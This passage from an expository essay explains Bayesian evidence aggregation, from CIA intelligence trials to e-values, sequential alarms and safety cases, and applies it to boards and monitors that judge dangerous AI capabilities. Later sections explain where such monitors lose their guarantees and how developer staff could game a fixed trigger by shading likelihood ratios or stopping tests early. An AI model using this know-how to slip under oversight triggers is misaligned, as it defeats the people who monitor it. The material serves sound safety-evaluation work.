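"Efficient" here means only that PIP reached more extreme odds from the same reports. There are no correct odds for an invented world, so PIP's may have been too extreme. They also favoured peace more strongly. When the people revising odds ended at 5 to 1 for peace, PIP was typically at about 12 to 1. Edwards could not tell which group was biased.

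He had better evidence from a smaller experiment in which the team could calculate the right answer. PIP's odds were roughly as close to it as one could hope, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough, and were far better than the odds people stated themselves. But he also cites a 1963 study by Kaplan, Lichtenstein and Newman in which people had to work out which target an enemy was bombing. When the task became very complicated, combining their ratios by machine gave slightly worse results than asking them directly for the answer.

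A computer also compounds any error the judges make consistently. If a reviewer in the five-result example exaggerated each result as much as the students did when judging single sticks for Eils and colleagues, the computer would calculate about 85% instead of 62.7%.

Overlapping reports cause a similar problem. Edwards's writers made the reports as unrelated as they could, and he conceded that this might have favoured PIP. When reports are related, the judge has to estimate each ratio given the earlier ones. Sometimes this makes the later report count for more. For example, a suspect's left-handedness is much stronger evidence if the judge already knows that the murderer struck from behind and to the left.

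### The CIA's trials

The CIA began testing Bayesian methods on real intelligence in 1967. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how analysts went back to the reports from before the Cuban missile crisis and judged how much each should have changed the odds that the Soviet Union would send strategic missiles to Cuba. They started at 10 to 1 against in January 1962. The odds fell to 3 to 1 against by mid-September, when the official estimate also judged missiles unlikely, and were even by the end of the first week of October.

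The analysts of 1967 knew the outcome, so this is weak evidence that the method would have worked in 1962. Their rules for handling duplicate and unreliable reports are more useful. They merged several reports of the same event into one item, so that heavy coverage wouldn't count as extra evidence. If a source might have made a report up, they raised the report's ratio to the power of the source's reliability. For example, a Cuban official had reportedly boasted that in September Cuba would be "the buckle" in a belt of bases. The analysts gave this report a ratio of 1.5 and its source a reliability of 0.5, so the report counted as 1.22.

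In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk reports a trial conducted before anyone knew the outcome. At the end of August 1969, six senior analysts from different CIA offices estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China in September. Their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave a new estimate and also judged how probable the week's main events would be if an attack was coming and if it wasn't. A coordinator used these judgments to calculate a second estimate by Bayes' rule.

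There was no attack, so lower estimates were better. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimate was always lower than the intuitive one. For the sixth it was always higher. But the five had all started at 40% or below and the sixth at 85%, so a method that pushed everyone further in the direction they already leaned would have produced the same pattern. Fisk didn't claim that the Bayesian method produced better forecasts in general. He thought its main benefit was as an accounting system. Before the trial, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts and nobody could check. Afterwards, anyone could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant while another had taken it as a strong sign of peace.

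By the mid-1970s, the CIA was using the method in regular reports on possible wars in Vietnam, between the Soviet Union and China, and in the Middle East. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, gives an invented rating of an Israeli minister's remark that the economy was one of "war and scarcity". If the minister would say this 99% of the time when Israel was planning an attack and 80% of the time when it wasn't, the remark raises the probability that Israel is planning an attack from 10% to 12%. Few analysts would change their minds over so small a difference, but the calculation keeps it in the running total.

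In Schweitzer's experience, the calculations moved towards "no war" earlier than the analysts' intuition did. But the answer was "no war" in all three series, so he couldn't say whether the method would have given early warning of a real war.

He acknowledged several problems with the method. Some analysts skewed their ratios when they disliked the direction of the total. The office reduced this by making the main chart anonymous and giving analysts a second chart, with their names on it, for their hunches. Readers tended to treat the numbers as more precise than they were. Analysts received reports of events but not of quiet weeks, so the coordinator sometimes asked them how probable it was that *only* these events would occur. NASA's engineers could have used the same question to account for the flights without O-ring damage. The office's own reports were at least three days old when they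 came out, which was too slow for a crisis. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, another CIA article, recommends the method for strategic warning but not for broad estimates, such as those of a country's politics, because these can't be reduced to the odds of one hypothesis.

### An alarm that anyone may check at any time

Checking an ordinary p-value after every result raises the risk of a false alarm, as it did with the pooled heart-attack trials. Statisticians have recently developed a measure called the e-value, which avoids this problem. It generalises the running product in Wald's test.

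An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against that hypothesis in a fair game. In the five-result example, a reviewer bets $1 against the hypothesis that the model is harmless. Every positive doubles the money, and every negative leaves four sevenths of it. A harmless model tests positive 30% of the time, so the average after one test is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = $1, which makes the game fair. The reviewer's money is the running product of the likelihood ratios.

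If the model is harmless, a reviewer who plans to stop at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it. If the chance were higher, the average winnings would exceed $1 and the game would not be fair. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the general rule that setting the alarm at 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α.

With five positives in a row, the product is 16 after the fourth result and 32 after the fifth, which sets off the alarm. If the third result is negative instead, the alarm comes two tests later:

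| Test | Result | Running product | Probability, from a prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 2 | 9.5% |
| 2 | Positive | 4 | 17.4% |
| 3 | Negative | 2.3 | 10.7% |
| 4 | Positive | 4.6 | 19.4% |
| 5 | Positive | 9.1 | 32.5% |
| 6 | Positive | 18.3 | 49.0% |
| 7 | Positive | 36.6 (alarm) | 65.8% |

The 5% limit applies however often the reviewer checks the results, even if they run a seventh test only because the sixth left them close to the threshold. A running total also keeps earlier results from being forgotten, and the reviewer doesn't have to fix the number of tests in advance.

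Like Wald's boundaries, an alarm at 20 ignores the prior and the harm a dangerous model could do. With a prior of 5%, a product of 20 means a probability of about 51%, so it suits an action threshold near 50%. For other thresholds, the reviewer can calculate

alarm level = odds at the action threshold / prior odds

With a threshold of 20%, the level is 4.75, and the reviewer should act after the third positive in a row. At that level, up to 21% of harmless models could set off the alarm at some point. Statisticians conventionally accept 5% false alarms, which corresponds to a level of 20. A board that used that level for every danger would wait far too long before acting on the most serious ones.

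The guarantee also depends on knowing how harmless models perform. If they test positive 40% of the time instead of 30%, the game favours the reviewer, and with unlimited testing the chance of a false alarm rises from at most 5% to between 32% and 40%. Kaur's complaint that laboratories rarely measure how acceptable models perform therefore applies here.

Overlapping tests break the guarantee too, because multiplying e-values is only safe when they are independent. But *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average of several e-values is still a valid e-value, even if they depend on each other. Five positives from copies of one test average 2, the value of a single positive. If three positives come from one method and two from an unrelated one, a reviewer can average within each method and multiply the two averages, which gives 4. This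 discards some evidence if the tests overlap only slightly, but the reviewer doesn't have to estimate how correlated the tests are.

### When the danger may appear later

After a long run of clean results, a running product is slow to reflect a capability that the model gains later. After five negatives, the product is 0.06. If further training then adds the capability and the next five tests are positive, the product rises only to 1.95. The reviewer has combined all ten results correctly, but the first five tested an earlier version of the model, so the product doesn't measure the evidence about the current one.

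The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by having the reviewer reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Five positives then always reach 32, however many clean results came before. The chart gets its name from the log-odds version, which uses a sum with a floor of zero. The CIA handled the same problem less neatly. It was always asking about the next 30 days, so the coordinator regularly dropped old evidence and recalculated from the analysts' original estimates.

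Because the running total has a floor, a harmless model tested for long enough will eventually set off the alarm. At an alarm level of 20, tests like those in the running example would produce a false alarm about once every 160 tests. A safety team that runs 15 tests on each new model would therefore get one false alarm for every ten or eleven harmless models, which seems tolerable if the team responds with a better test.

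Vaccine safety monitoring also uses running totals. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink links the records of several health care organisations, and analysts regularly compare the number of, for example, seizures after vaccination with the number they would expect without the vaccine. They don't know in advance how much a harmful vaccine would raise the risk, so they use whatever increase fits the data best. If they expect 10 seizures and find 18, the best fit is 1.8 times the normal risk, and the data are about 13 times as probable at that risk as at the normal one.

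This ratio overstates the evidence because the analysts choose the increase after seeing the data. They therefore can't use the simple 1/α rule, and instead calculate a stricter alarm level from the planned length of the surveillance, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at, for example, 5%. An alarm leads to a closer look at patients' records before anyone withdraws a vaccine. The method works well when patients and their doctors each see only one case and nobody sees the pattern, but it requires a known background rate, which AI evaluators seldom have.

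### First uses on AI systems

Auditors of AI systems often choose each test based on earlier failures and stop when they think they have seen enough, typically after 10 to 50 cases. Ordinary statistical methods don't account for this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-values in such audits to test the claim that a system performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs.

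Suppose "acceptably" means a success rate of 90%, and the auditor suspects that the rate is only 70% on medical questions from children. Each failure is three times as probable if the auditor is right as it would be at the 90% rate, and each success is 0.78 times as probable. The auditor multiplies these ratios together as results come in, so three failures in a row from the start bring the product to 27 and set off an alarm set at 20. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

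If the auditor finds nothing, a second running product can show that this auditor's strategy won't find a weakness. That would mean there is no weakness only if the auditor were good enough to find any weakness eventually.

Other work applies the same mathematics to an AI system while it is running. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 method, E-valuator, in which a second program scores the system's work after every step. The running product compares how probable those scores would be if the final answer were going to be wrong with how probable they would be if it were going to be right. Developers must estimate these probabilities from past examples, so the guarantee is no longer exact and depends on which examples they had. They have plenty of examples of wrong answers but may have almost none of dangerous capabilities.

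If auditors search for hundreds of different bad behaviours, they will seem to find a few by chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) limits the expected share of false findings among those auditors report. Its review of earlier automated auditing finds little systematic work on how reliable the results are.

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is a different kind of running total. British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers are supposed to maintain them from the start of development until the system is retired. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates that connect each safety claim to continuous evaluation and live measurements, so that a new result would update the argument it affects.

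This method keeps a running total of the doubts about each part of an argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) put numbers on a fragment of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. Someone who was 95% sure of each should be only 70% sure of the whole. A board that was satisfied with every component could therefore misaggregate the evidence and be too reassured, even if it had received no warnings.

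Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, though trying improved the argument. They also note that the result applies to a chain of independent claims. If several separate arguments each supported the conclusion, the developer could be less sure of any one of them.

No known study has tested whether any of these methods helps a safety board judge a dangerous capability. Their mathematical guarantees are solid, but the ratios a board would enter are mostly guesses.

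### Showing earlier results with each new one

A much simpler option is for a board to put every past result on the same page as the latest one. This should help reviewers who compare each result with the original 5%, and teams that each know about only one warning, as may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. The laboratory evidence is mixed, because people also underreact when they see a whole sample at once, and they tend to average the results.

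Showing people the current total is riskier. Edwards ran a second trial with 11 of the students from his first. All of them judged ratios for the computer, but six could see the overall odds as they worked. Those six moved the total only 65% as far as the others, measured in log odds. Edwards suspected that they adjusted their ratios until the total looked right to them, which would bring back the caution that the system was meant to remove. The size of the effect is very uncertain with so few people, but the shading of ratios at the CIA is similar.

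So the people who judge a new result should see the earlier results, so they can spot overlap, but not the total. The people who decide what to do should see both. Edwards warned that this would be hard to enforce, and on a small board the two groups may be the same people. They could at least write down the ratio before anyone calculates the new total.

### Writing down probabilities

Recording each ratio, with an estimate before and after it, makes misaggregation visible. Fisk's trial is the best evidence that experts can keep such a record under realistic conditions and that doing so shows why they disagree. Whether it also leads to better decisions is unknown.

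The obvious danger is false precision. A reviewer who writes "2" may mean "somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5". After five positives, the board should see the full range this implies, from 28.6% to 83.7%, as well as the 62.7% estimate. If both ends are above the action threshold, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to act.

Staff may also record numbers lower than their real estimates if they expect a court or newspaper to read them. Anonymous entries might help, as they did at the CIA, but they make it harder to learn which reviewers have good judgement.

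### Fixing the trigger in advance

A trigger the board sets before testing, such as a running product of 20, prevents reviewers from raising the standard as evidence comes in. But NASA repeatedly waived its launch constraint, so any waiver should need approval from someone the trigger does not inconvenience.

Developers can also game a trigger. If a developer's staff give each positive result a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2, the product after five positives is 18.9, which is below a trigger of 20, and nobody could prove that 1.8 was dishonest. The staff could also use a ratio of 2 but stop testing after the fourth positive, when the product is 16. To make this harder, outside assessors could set the ratios before the results are known, and the rule could require another test whenever the product is close to the trigger.

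A single trigger forces the board to choose between false alarms and delay, and adding a second makes the choice easier. At a product of 5, the board might postpone the release and commission a stronger test, and at 20 it might hold the model back until it has better safeguards. In the five-result example, the board would postpone after the third positive and hold the model back after the fifth. If the tests are independent and the ratios are right, the board would ever postpone at most 20% of harmless models and hold back at most 5%.
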